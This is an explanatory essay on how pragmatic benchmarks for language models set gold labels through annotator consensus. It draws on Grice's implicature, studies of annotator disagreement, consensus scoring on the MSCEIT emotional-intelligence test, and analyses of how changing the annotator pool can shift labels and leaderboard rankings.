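# Human consensus as the gold label for judgements about what a speaker means

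## Utterances with several readings, and what a gold label is

A pragmatic benchmark tests whether a language model understands what people mean by their words, including what they leave unsaid. Each test item needs an answer to score the model against, which researchers call the gold label. Most benchmark builders show the item to several readers, known as annotators, and adopt the interpretation on which enough of them agree. But careful readers often disagree about what a remark implies, so a model can lose a point for an interpretation that a sensible person would also have chosen.

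### What is said and what is implied

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how context influences meaning. Its best-known theory comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice imagined two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The second speaker literally said that the friend has so far stayed out of prison, but might have meant that he is the type to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice introduced the word "implicature" for this kind of unspoken meaning.

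Grice's explanation of how hearers work out what a speaker means starts from the Cooperative Principle, the expectation that people will contribute what the conversation requires at that point. The principle covers four groups of maxims: give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner). Suppose a speaker says *p*, which on its own seems unhelpful or irrelevant. The hearer assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a further thought *q* that would make saying *p* reasonable. If the speaker can also expect the hearer to work this out, the speaker has conversationally implicated *q*.

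*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a benchmark of implied meaning in questions, gives the example of a timid house guest who says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting beside an open, drafty window. Taken literally, the question is about the host's bodily sensations, which would be a slightly odd thing to ask about. The draft is a better explanation for the question, since a guest who feels it would want the window shut and the host is close enough to shut it. So the host gets up and closes the window. The guest doesn't ask directly because of timidity, and people often find it more polite to imply something than to assert it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* notes.

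Grice defined implicature for statements, and the same entry excludes meaning conveyed by a question from the technical term, though it calls the two similar in many important ways. The encyclopedia's entry on *Paul Grice* uses the term more loosely, illustrating conversational implicature with "Could you close the door?" Benchmark builders generally follow the looser usage.

The reasoning about the window is plausible, but it doesn't exclude other readings. The host is the one sitting in the draft, and a considerate guest might really be worried about the host's comfort. Grice anticipated such cases. When several explanations would each make a remark cooperative, he took the implied meaning to be a disjunction of them (this or that or the other). If the list of explanations has no clear end, the implied meaning is indeterminate to the same degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy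 gives a further example, "I ate some of the cookies". A speaker could properly use that sentence to mean that some cookies are left, to admit by understatement to having eaten them all, or to convey not knowing whether any remain. Critics count this as a weakness in Grice's theory, because the theory is supposed to let hearers calculate the implicature. For a benchmark builder, it means that some items have more than one good answer, however well the annotators work.

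### From an utterance to a scored item

Arai and Ren turn the window scene into a multiple-choice question. The annotator sees the guest's question, the one-sentence context and five candidate comments, and picks the comment most likely to be implied. The candidates are an instruction to the host to put on a jacket, a protest at an act of cruelty, a request to close the window, an offer to turn on the heater, and a literal question about whether the host is cold. Each wrong option is meant to fit the guest's question in some other setting, so that neither a person nor a model can discard it on wording alone.

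Other builders label their options by type. In one item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression alternatives* (2026), a woman called Betsy is asked how a friend performed at a talent show and answers only "Alex sang a song." The target answer is that the performance was dull. A second option repeats the literal content, and two distractors concern Betsy's fondness for talent shows and her supposed love for Alex. Someone who thinks Betsy is dodging the question has no matching option, although avoidance is the target answer in a companion item where she replies by praising a different performer. Only interpretations on the list can receive any support. Arai and Ren acknowledge that their own format has the same limit and may hide reasonable alternatives.

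Each annotator's choice is a vote. If *n* annotators read an item and *n<sub>k</sub>* of them choose option *k*, that option's share is *n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*, and the shares of all the options make up the item's vote distribution. If the largest share reaches the threshold the builders set, that option becomes the consensus reading and serves as the gold label. Suppose four of five annotators read the window item as a request to close the window, and one reads it as a literal question. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.8 the request becomes the gold label.

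The model then faces the same item. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2023), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, read the answer off the model's probabilities: they compared the probability that the model gave to each answer number and counted the item as correct if the gold option's number came out highest. They also ran every item in five random orders, because a model may favour a particular number whatever stands beside it. Arai and Ren instead had the model write out its chosen option with a short explanation. Either way the usual summary is accuracy:

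accuracy = (items on which the model's choice matches the gold label) / (all items scored)

This count is all-or-nothing. In the hypothetical vote above, a model scores zero on the item whether it picks the literal question, which one annotator in five chose, or the protest about cruelty, which nobody chose.

A gold label need not come from a vote. Expert researchers wrote the items that Hu and colleagues used, and chose the target interpretation as they wrote each one. Hu and colleagues add in a footnote that these answers are "correct" only in a normative sense, since people vary widely in how they use non-literal language. Some writers use separate terms for the two kinds of label. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use "gold" mainly for expert labels and "silver" for labels made by combining votes. In the broader sense, a gold label is whatever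 answer counts as correct in scoring, so an accuracy figure alone does not show how the labels were chosen.

*Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys 57 papers on datasets for evaluating pragmatic ability. Implicature recurs in these papers, often as indirect answers, such as when a shopkeeper who is asked for paste replies "I sell rubber cement". Indirect requests belong with speech acts, the things people do by speaking. In one of Hu and colleagues' items, a wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband whether he is going out. In sarcasm and irony items, the task is to work out what a speaker means by words that don't fit the situation, as when a father remarks how pleasant it is in the car while his children fight in the back seat. Work on politeness deals with tact and social standing, and researchers there sometimes ask trained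 people for ratings on a scale instead of a single right answer. Ma and colleagues found that most evaluation consists of automatic comparison with annotated labels, and that only 11 of the 57 papers offered any data in a language other than English.

### Why annotators disagree

Agreement varies widely from one item to the next. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which 51 annotators sorted 30 prompts into three classes of implied meaning. On the median prompt, about 72% of them chose the most popular class. That share ranged from 100% down to 43%, or 22 of the 51 annotators, on the most divided prompt. A split like that can have different causes, three of which matter most here.

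The simplest is a mistake. An annotator reading the window item quickly might miss the word "guest", imagine the host speaking, and vote for the offer to turn on the heater. The same person would withdraw the vote if they saw the item again. Slips like this are probably common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. That figure doesn't directly measure carelessness, though, because a person who is torn between two interpretations will also answer differently on different days.

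A second cause is a context that leaves the meaning open. Arai and Ren asked people to write scenes in which a given question would carry a given intention. One writer had to make "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" into an insult, and wrote about a husband who asks his wife this after her attempt at a home-cooked meal has failed. The intended reading, which is what the item's author wanted the question to convey, was that her cooking is poor. Arai and Ren point out that the husband could just as well be consoling her or thanking her for trying, since the scene doesn't describe his tone or the state of the marriage. An annotator who chooses consolation is not mistaken, because consolation is a second reading, a defensible interpretation other than the gold label. If a substantial share of careful readers prefer it, the item is contested. Adding annotators would give a more precise measure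 of the split but would not remove it.

Readers' backgrounds also affect how they interpret the same words. Someone raised in a household where guests never ask for anything outright will hear "Don't you feel cold?" as a plain request. Someone used to blunt requests may hear it as concern, reasoning that a guest who wanted the window closed would have said so. Both may be sure of their reading and right about the people they grew up with. Xu and Jurgens report that, in another kind of annotation, members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. They also caution that demographic attributes don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, and that knowing a person's group doesn't tell you how that person will vote.

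Published classifications of why annotators disagree differ somewhat. Many derive from a framework by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, which *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) summarises as three sources: ambiguity in the task, ambiguity in the input, and the attitude of the annotator. Ambiguity in the task includes vague instructions. If annotators are asked to label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ...", some will mark a place and others an organisation, until someone tells them which to use for a government. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories under three headings. Some of the disagreement came from uncertainty about what the sentences meant, and some from annotators' biases and quirks of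 the task.

The votes alone do not show why annotators disagreed. Four votes to one could mean that one person misclicked, that the scene supports two interpretations, or that the fifth annotator comes from somewhere with different manners. A builder can discard a careless vote or rewrite a scene that gives too little context, but a difference in manners raises the question of whose manners the benchmark is supposed to test. After reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten people who had worked on annotation projects, Harvey and colleagues argue more generally that problems that look alike in the finished labels often need different corrections, depending on their cause.

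### No check outside the readers

The people who write gold labels for an arithmetic benchmark also make mistakes, but the correct answer doesn't depend on what anybody believes. If five annotators agree that 17 × 24 is 398, a sixth person can add up seventeen 24s, get 408, and show that all five are wrong.

The answer to the window item can't be checked by anything like adding up the 24s. The guest is fictional, so nobody can ask what the guest meant. The item's author can say what they intended, but as the dinner scene shows, an author can intend one reading and write a context that supports several. An expert can argue from Grice's maxims, but that argument also depends on a judgement about what a reasonable hearer would conclude. Harvey and colleagues place the intent of a speaker at the "extremely subjective" end of annotation tasks, and say that ground truth in general may be unknown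 or contested. Some answers are still better than others. In an example of theirs, anyone can see that a photograph of a tree does not show a strawberry, even without knowing the tree's species. Similarly, the window scene doesn't support reading the guest's words as a protest about cruelty, even if it leaves some doubt about whether they are a request or an expression of concern.

These benchmarks therefore rely on human agreement much more than arithmetic benchmarks do, and there is a decent argument for this. On Grice's account, a speaker implicates something only when the speaker thinks the hearer can work it out, so what ordinary hearers work out is evidence about what the item tests. Popular opinion about the product of two numbers has no such connection to the answer. Harvey and colleagues object that annotators who agree may share a misunderstanding or have followed an ambiguous instruction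 in the same way. Agreement shows that a result is repeatable, but not that it is correct.

Strong agreement among people on one reading is good evidence that the context supports it. To mark a model wrong for choosing another reading, a benchmark builder also needs some reason to think that the context supports that reading much less well, and the number of votes for the most popular reading is only indirect evidence of that. Two 2026 benchmarks of implied meaning treat disagreement very differently. DRInQ keeps only the items on which at least four of five annotators agree, while CEI keeps every item and reports very low agreement.

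## Deciding whose reading counts as correct

Before counting votes, a benchmark builder has to decide what the votes are supposed to establish. The builder can choose between four standards: the speaker's own report, the item author's design, expert judgement, and the consensus of ordinary readers. These can lead to different gold labels for the same question. If the husband in the dinner scene were real, he could say what he meant. The scene's writer intended an insult, but a linguist might call the question open, and ordinary readers might mostly hear consolation.

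### The speaker's own report

A speaker's report measures what the speaker meant, whether or not anybody understood it. It suits a benchmark that tests whether a model can recover people's real attitudes from what they write, such as when a reviewer sarcastically praises a broken kettle. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) collected such reports from Twitter users. Each person supplied links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, all at least 48 hours old so that nobody could write one for the survey. They also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrased it to say the same thing plainly.

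Oprea and Magdy then showed the tweets to outsiders, with three annotators per tweet, and took the majority label. Of the 459 tweets in their results, the writers had meant 87 sarcastically. The majority recognised 61 of these, a recall of 0.70. It also labelled 50 other tweets sarcastic, so only 61 of the 111 tweets it labelled sarcastic were meant that way, a precision of 0.55. The combined F-score is 0.616. The majority agreed with the writer on 383 tweets, or 83%, slightly more than the 81% that would have come from labelling every tweet non-sarcastic.

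Some of the sarcasm is hard to recognize without knowing the author. One author wrote that the worst part of quitting cigarettes is running into old schoolmates at a vape shop. The author explained that this was an exaggeration because many things about quitting are harder. A stranger could easily take it for a sincere complaint.

Oprea and Magdy conclude that outsiders' sarcasm labels should not be trusted. That follows if the aim is to recover what the writers intended, but the writers' labels are the wrong ones for testing how a tweet comes across. For that purpose, the 26 sarcastic tweets that the majority missed are failed jokes. The choice of labels also matters for models. Sarcasm detectors of the time had reached F-scores as high as 0.874 on datasets labelled in other ways, but none got above 0.364 against the writers' labels. The tweets also differed between datasets, so the change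 of labels probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

Speakers can misremember or misdescribe what they meant. Oprea and Magdy asked a trained linguist to read each author's explanation of their sarcastic tweet and reject the tweet if the explanation was unclear or unjustified, so an author's claim of sarcasm counted only when the linguist found it convincing. After all the checks, 777 of 1,236 sarcastic tweets remained. Only one of the 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets, which needed no explanation, was removed, so the linguist presumably made most of the rejections.

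Treating a hashtag such as #sarcasm as the author's report takes much less work than asking the author. In an older dataset that Oprea and Magdy re-examined, annotators who read the tweets without the tags judged that 58% of the tagged tweets were not sarcastic. Some people who used the tag may have been talking about sarcasm rather than being sarcastic. Others may have added it because they doubted that anyone would notice the sarcasm otherwise.

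A builder with access to real speakers can also keep both the speakers' labels and the readers' labels. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduced the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, for which people wrote replies to described situations and rated their own sarcasm on a six-point scale. In the first part of the collection, six other people rated each writer's replies. Anyone using the corpus can score a model against the writers' ratings or the readers' ratings and see where the two differ.

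### The item author's design

Most pragmatic benchmarks use invented speakers, so the closest substitute for the speaker's own report is the intention of the person who wrote the item. Labels based on that intention can be used to measure whether a reader makes the inference the writer built into the scene. This suits benchmark builders who want to test a particular inference or study how models go wrong. Hu and colleagues used items in which each wrong option represented a type of mistake, so they could see that when the best models erred, they mostly chose the literal meaning.

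To check the scenes, they also gave 30 people only the remark and the question about it, without the story. Accuracy fell most for irony and much less for indirect requests and metaphors. If people still choose the target answer without the story, the item tests knowledge of a common expression more than use of context.

Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, tested 20 native English speakers on short scenes with two possible interpretations, one of which counted as correct. On the sarcasm items, participants chose the correct option 99.2% of the time, whereas the majority vote of Oprea and Magdy's outside readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, since Kang's participants had a context and a choice between two written interpretations. But the gap suggests that people who write test items can do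 a lot to make the intended and perceived meanings coincide, though the sarcasm they test is then tidier than what people actually post.

The same participants did worse on items where a speaker describes a cause in a roundabout way, for example by calling intruders "the reason behind the passing of the victims" when "killed" would do. They chose the designed answer only 79.2% of the time. The answer key can't show whether the other responses came from readers missing something or from the author overestimating what the wording conveys.

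Kang discusses one item whose design is open to doubt. In a warehouse, Alex says "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board." The intended implicature is that she could have painted it but didn't, and the literal option is that she could and did. Kang acknowledges that a reader might reasonably conclude that she had the ability but that nobody knows whether she used it. The options did not include that reading. Item authors can easily miss such gaps because they know the answer before they write the context. To guard against this, DRInQ starts from an intended reading and then uses annotators' votes to decide whether to keep the item.

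### Expert judgement

An expert label records the conclusion of someone trained to analyse the kind of meaning in question. Expert labels suit distinctions that ordinary readers have no reason to know. For example, the linguist who checked the *iSarcasm* explanations also sorted the tweets into categories such as satire, understatement and rhetorical question. People can enjoy an understatement without knowing the term for it. It is less obvious that training helps someone judge what a speaker meant.

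Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, examined a widely used dataset of indirect answers, most of whose labels seem to come from undergraduate linguistics students. In one item, the question "Have you found another school for the children?" gets the reply "We're still shopping around." The dataset gives the implied answer as "yes". Korde and Resnik disagree, because people who are still shopping around haven't yet found a suitable school. In another item, a man who is asked whether someone ever fell back on a run replies "All the time, sir", which Korde and Resnik regard as a direct answer with no implicature. Crowd workers in an earlier experiment had matched the dataset's labels 86% of the time on average, and at least some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct.

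Korde and Resnik are persuasive about the school because they give a reason that anyone can check against the words. The dataset contains only the students' verdict, and its creators describe how the labelling was done in a single sentence. An expert label is worth more when it includes the reasoning, because a second expert can then find any mistakes.

### Applying a rule or reporting a reading

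Experts can also write down their judgement as rules for others to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation. The guidelines contain one view of the correct labels, and annotators are supposed to apply it even if they disagree. In descriptive annotation, the builder asks annotators for their own views and treats the answers like survey responses.

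To show how much this matters, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered a descriptive question, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. The table gives the average agreement between annotators and Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

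| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Telling the third group that criteria existed and defining the key term for them did not improve their agreement. They also tended to disagree about the same posts as the first group, which suggests that they relied on their own views. These results concern hate speech rather than implicature, but a builder of a pragmatic benchmark who defines "implied meaning" in two sentences and then asks annotators for the correct option is probably collecting personal readings too.

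Under prescriptive instructions, disagreement indicates that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines don't cover the case, so the builder can retrain the annotator or rewrite the rule. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement may be what the builder wanted to record, or it may come from a careless annotator, and the builder has no stated right answer to tell these apart. Low agreement then indicates something about how subjective the task is, but little about the quality of the annotators' work.

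Suppose a dataset builder gave annotators a prescriptive rule to label a question as a request if the speaker would benefit from some action and the hearer can easily perform it. Annotators would agree almost perfectly that a house guest who asks "Don't you feel cold?" wants the window closed. But they would also have to label a thirsty guest's idle question about the age of the kitchen tap as a request for water. A social media company can define what counts as hateful on its own platform, but no one has that kind of authority over what guests mean. High agreement shows that annotators can follow a rule, but showing that the rule is right requires a separate argument.

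If builders do use rules, they should record which rule produced each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this and found only one earlier annotation method, for antisemitic posts, that required it. With such a record, a critic who objects to a label can see whether to blame the rule or the person who applied it.

Most consensus benchmarks ask a descriptive question and then reduce the answers to one label. Röttger and colleagues object to this combination because a survey is meant to show the range of views, and a majority vote hides it. A benchmark builder can reply that the most common reading in a population is a fact about that population, and that a benchmark may test whether models can predict it. On that defence, a model that chooses a less common reading has mispredicted the vote, but it takes a further argument to show that it has misunderstood the speaker.

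### The case for consensus, and two hard cases

A further argument is that what a remark conveys depends on what a competent audience that knows the context would take the speaker to mean. Annotators are a sample of that audience, so their shared understanding is evidence of the remark's meaning and also helps determine it.

Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005), in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, draw an analogy from the history of dictionaries. Before Noah Webster's dictionary, anyone writing a vocabulary test for American colonists had no reference book that defined "hickory". Professors at Oxford and Cambridge were the obvious experts, but they would probably have resisted American usage. Legree and colleagues think it would have been more reasonable to survey a representative sample of English-speaking colonists. The colonists couldn't all have been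 wrong about "hickory", because the word meant whatever they regularly used it to mean.

The analogy works well for indirect phrases with a settled use, such as "Could you close the door?", but less well for a new remark in an unusual situation, where there is no established practice to survey.

Suppose the house guest is a real person who is sincerely worried that the host will catch a chill, but four of five annotators hear a request to close the window. The consensus label is "request", even though the guest made no request and could truthfully say so. People often distinguish what they meant from how it came across, as when they apologise for the latter. Consensus measures how the words came across, but benchmark questions usually ask what the speaker meant. Hu and colleagues ask what a character "might be trying to convey", and Kang asks which interpretation the speaker more likely intended.

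This objection applies fully to real utterances such as tweets, but less to invented ones, because a fictional guest has no private thoughts for the majority to get wrong. We can only ask which reading of an invented utterance the text best supports, and a group of careful readers is a reasonable judge of that.

In the second case, a minority knows something the others don't. Two departments settle a long quarrel over a meeting room, and an employee remarks, "Peace for our time." Four annotators hear relief. The fifth recognises Neville Chamberlain's phrase about the Munich agreement of 1938, which Hitler broke within six months, and hears a prediction that the truce won't last. The fifth annotator has better evidence, and the other four would probably change their votes if they learned where the phrase comes from.

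A defender of consensus can say that the four annotators were not a competent audience for this remark. That seems right, but then the vote count alone no longer decides the label. Somebody has to say what a competent reader knows, which depends on whom the employee was talking to. The remark is plainly sardonic if the employee said it to a historian. If the listeners were colleagues who had never heard of Munich, it would be a private joke at best, since on Grice's account a speaker implicates only what the hearer can be expected to work out. The fifth annotator could also be reading too much into the remark, if the employee picked up the phrase without knowing its history. Disagreement from an informed minority is a reason to review an item, though the minority may still be wrong.

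### Consensus scoring in tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades in connection with the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, or MSCEIT. The test asks, for example, how much happiness a photographed face expresses, and like implied meaning, the answer can't be looked up. One scoring method gives credit in proportion to the number of people who answered the same way. Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2001), in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*, explain that if 56% of the sample sees a moderate amount of happiness in a face, a test-taker who agrees earns 0.56 points. Over a test of *m* items:

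total score = *p*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(*a*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *p<sub>m</sub>*(*a<sub>m</sub>*)

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the test-taker's answer to item *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*) is the share of the sample that gave the same answer. Each term is largest when the test-taker picks the most popular answer, so the highest possible total belongs to someone who does that every time. A person who sees more in a face than the sample did can only lose points by saying so. A benchmark with majority gold labels has the same ceiling, and is harsher, because the annotator who recognised Chamberlain would score zero on that item instead of 0.2.

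Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews suggested in 2001 that consensus scoring might measure conformity, and pointed out that an artist who finds an original way to express an emotion may be the emotionally intelligent one. They also found that consensus and expert scores hardly agreed on the MSCEIT's predecessor. The general factors from the two scoring methods had a correlation of only 0.26, and the experts were two of the test's developers.

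Mayer and colleagues replied with a better panel, made up of 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers. They had the panel answer the MSCEIT, then scored over 2,000 test-takers by the proportion of these experts who gave the same answers. These scores correlated at 0.98 with scores based on the general sample. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0*, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues (2003) added that the experts agreed with one another more than ordinary respondents did, especially on questions where research gives clearer answers, such as those about emotions in faces.

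Mayer and colleagues argued that experts on emotion agree with the public because they learn largely by attending to what people in general feel and recognise, and so end up with a cleaner version of the common view. In physics, experts and the public can disagree, since many people think that heavy objects fall faster and experiments show otherwise. Mayer and colleagues answered the concern about conformity by comparing their test to reading comprehension. Good readers are not considered conformists, even though the right answer is also the point that everybody else, or the established experts, took from the passage.

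The reply deals well with the complaint that the two methods conflict, but it does much less to address the concern that consensus scoring overlooks perceptive test-takers. If replacing the public's answers with the experts' leaves almost everyone's relative score unchanged, expert scoring can hardly be identifying many people whom consensus scoring missed. There may be few such people, or the questions may not let them show their ability. In a rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast*, the critics acknowledged the improved convergence but still considered scoring a problem.

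Later evidence points to the questions. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) used expert scoring to analyse the answers of 729 people in French-speaking Belgium. Most items were too easy to distinguish between people of high ability, and on several the ablest people tended to choose a different answer from the one the experts preferred. The study estimated ability from the test itself, so this doesn't independently prove that those people were more perceptive. On 12 of the 141 items, expert and consensus scores were unrelated or ran in opposite directions. The choice of standard makes a real difference on those few items, which the near-perfect overall correlation hides.

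The test's scoring method has since changed again. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes two other methods the field considered, which were asking the person in the photograph or story what they had felt, and taking the answers from a single theory of emotion. The first is close to relying on the speaker's report, and the second to relying on the item author's design. Both had familiar faults, since some people report idiosyncratic feelings and not everyone accepts the theory. For the new version, eight psychologists with research records in the area scored every option, using manuals that summarised the research. They then discussed their disagreements and discarded six of the original 159 items because they lacked a clear answer.

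Discussion gives a well-informed minority a chance to persuade the others, which a vote count does not. In a panel like this, the annotator who recognised "Peace for our time" could have told the others about Munich. But the panel's final answers are then no longer independent, so agreement among eight people after a meeting is weaker evidence than agreement before it, particularly if one of them is senior or argues well.

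## Choosing and screening the annotators

A consensus label records the reading that one group of people preferred, and another group might have preferred a different one. Builders often recruit whoever is easy to reach. The annotators for CEI, for example, were students. Every rule about who may take part and whose votes to discard alters the annotator pool (the population from which a builder recruits and screens annotators), which can change the gold labels.

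### Language, country and age

Builders of English benchmarks usually want fluent readers, and many use country of residence as a rough guide to fluency. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion understanding, recruited only residents of the UK and the US so that its annotators would have comparable English. This removes some misreadings caused by weak English, but it also excludes fluent speakers in India or Ireland, who may interpret the same sentence differently.

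Irony is a good place to look for such differences, because a reader has to decide whether the speaker is being literal. *EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) contains 3,000 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit, each a post and a reply, with 600 each from Australia, India, Ireland, the UK and the US. About 15 native English speakers from each country, hired through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, judged whether the replies were ironic. Each annotator labelled 200 exchanges drawn from all five countries, and most exchanges received five votes. The Indian annotators were Indian nationals living elsewhere, because Prolific had nobody available in India.

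At least one annotator disagreed with the others on two-thirds of the exchanges. Frenda and colleagues then compared each person's labels with the majority's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels. Irish annotators averaged 0.500 and Indian annotators 0.413, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Annotators who identified as Asian averaged 0.414 and those who identified as White 0.493 (p = 0.026). These results are only suggestive, because the annotators were grouped in six ways and any grouping might have shown a difference by chance. Some gap is also to be expected when four-fifths of the votes come from other countries.

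Frenda and colleagues trained a separate language model on each group's votes and ran all the models on the same 553 exchanges to see how far the groups' labels differed. Models trained on different nationalities agreed on 88% to 97% of the exchanges, while models trained on different generations agreed on only 71% to 87%, so age seems to have mattered more than country. However, the oldest generation had only three annotators, and some of the variation may come from training on different samples rather than from different perceptions of irony.

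Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024), in *MultiPICo*, extended the design to nine languages and 25 regional varieties, with 506 annotators casting 94,342 votes on 18,778 exchanges. The English part is essentially EPIC again, so the new evidence comes from the other eight languages. They measured how strongly an exchange divided people along group lines:

polarisation = (average agreement within the groups) × (1 − agreement among all annotators)

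Agreement is 1 when everyone votes the same way and 0 when the votes split evenly. In one exchange, someone curses Zeus for making them mortal and gets the reply "Damn you Zeus!" Two men called the reply ironic and two women said it wasn't. Agreement was therefore 1 within each gender and 0 overall, so the polarisation by gender is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. Small groups often split this way by chance, so Casola and colleagues also calculated the index for random groups of the same sizes.

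Grouping annotators by generation gave polarisation 12% to 17% above the random level in seven of the nine languages. Grouping them by nationality gave about 4% in English, German and Spanish, 14% in Portuguese and 20% in French. The low English figure is poor evidence that nationality hardly matters in that language. Fifteen annotators with 200 exchanges each supply 3,000 votes, or about one vote per country on each English exchange, and a single vote can't show disagreement within a country. French and Portuguese, where the differences were larger, had only two nationalities each and so more votes from each country on every exchange.

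Casola and colleagues also looked for a connection between annotators and texts from their own country. Among exchanges that most Indian annotators found ironic, polarisation was higher on Indian texts (0.50) than on texts from the other four countries (0.35 to 0.39). An example in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) suggests why local knowledge could matter. The post recalls when people paid in annas and half annas, and the reply is "How old are you?" A reader who knows that India replaced the anna in 1957 can easily hear a joke about the poster's age. But the pattern isn't general, since polarisation among Australian annotators was lowest on Australian texts.

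Later researchers have mostly used the two corpora to build models that predict how particular people or groups will vote. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that used MultiPICo and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, and *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) trained models on EPIC. These projects reuse the original votes, so they add little evidence about how countries differ.

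Recruiting annotators in another country also requires items that make sense there. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) adapted two pragmatic benchmarks into Slovene. In one English item, a mother calls her son's new girlfriend "100% polyester", meaning that she behaves unnaturally. They replaced this with a Slovene idiom about playing blind man's buff. One of the benchmarks had already been translated from Korean into English, and they found some of its English items hard to follow until they checked the other language versions. If annotators in two countries vote differently on a translated item, the translation may be the cause.

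### Experts, crowd workers and "Whose Gold?"

For some items, the relevant expertise is familiarity with a community. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, built a benchmark of indirect and playful comments from Chinese social media, where people often rely on puns and on catchphrases from a particular site. Their seven trained annotators were all native speakers and heavy users of social media. An outsider would miss many of the jokes. At three stages, a second annotator rechecked 200 decisions and agreed with 86% to 91% of them. This is good evidence that the team applied its standards consistently, but weaker evidence about Chinese readers in general, because seven people with the same training and similar habits may share blind spots.

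*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), the most detailed study of replacing one pool of annotators with another, analysed datasets in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Its disagreement rates may not hold for pragmatic benchmarks, where annotators judge what a speaker implied, but its reasoning about leaderboards applies more widely.

The larger dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed half the time, and when a group's two members disagree, its "majority" depends on a tie-breaking rule. Depending on the rule, experts and crowd workers named opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons.

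To avoid choosing a rule, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the expert and crowd pools were each unanimous. The two pools still disagreed on 23.6% of them. They named opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and in the remaining disagreements one pool called a tie. A second dataset, MT-Bench, had 246 items on which its own authors and a group of recruited experts were each unanimous. These two groups disagreed on 30.5% of the items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

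Some of this disagreement may come from chance rather than from differences between the pools. Suppose that experts and crowd workers have identical tastes, and that on some comparison 70% of each group prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. If two people are drawn from each group and each pair is unanimous, the pairs will still pick opposite winners about 26% of the time. MultiPref has only two annotators per pool on each item, so it can't show how much of the 9.2% is due to chance. A builder has reason to worry either way, because hiring a new set of annotators could change the labels.

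Despite these differences, the six models ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels in both datasets. Reversals that favoured one model were largely offset by those that favoured its rivals. Jha then asked whether a larger leaderboard would be equally stable.

Switching from expert to crowd labels moved each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models trade places if the lower one gains enough on the higher one to close the gap between them. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If such differences follow a normal distribution, the chance of a swap is

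*p* = P(*Z* > gap / 2.6)

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The closest pair on the MultiPref board were 0.8 points apart, which gives a 38% chance of swapping. They happened not to.

Jha next imagined *K* models spaced evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points. Adding models narrows the gaps and creates more pairs that could swap. If we treat the pairs as independent, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*−1</sup>. This formula closely matches Jha's estimates in the last column below.

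| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance that at least one model is displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 |

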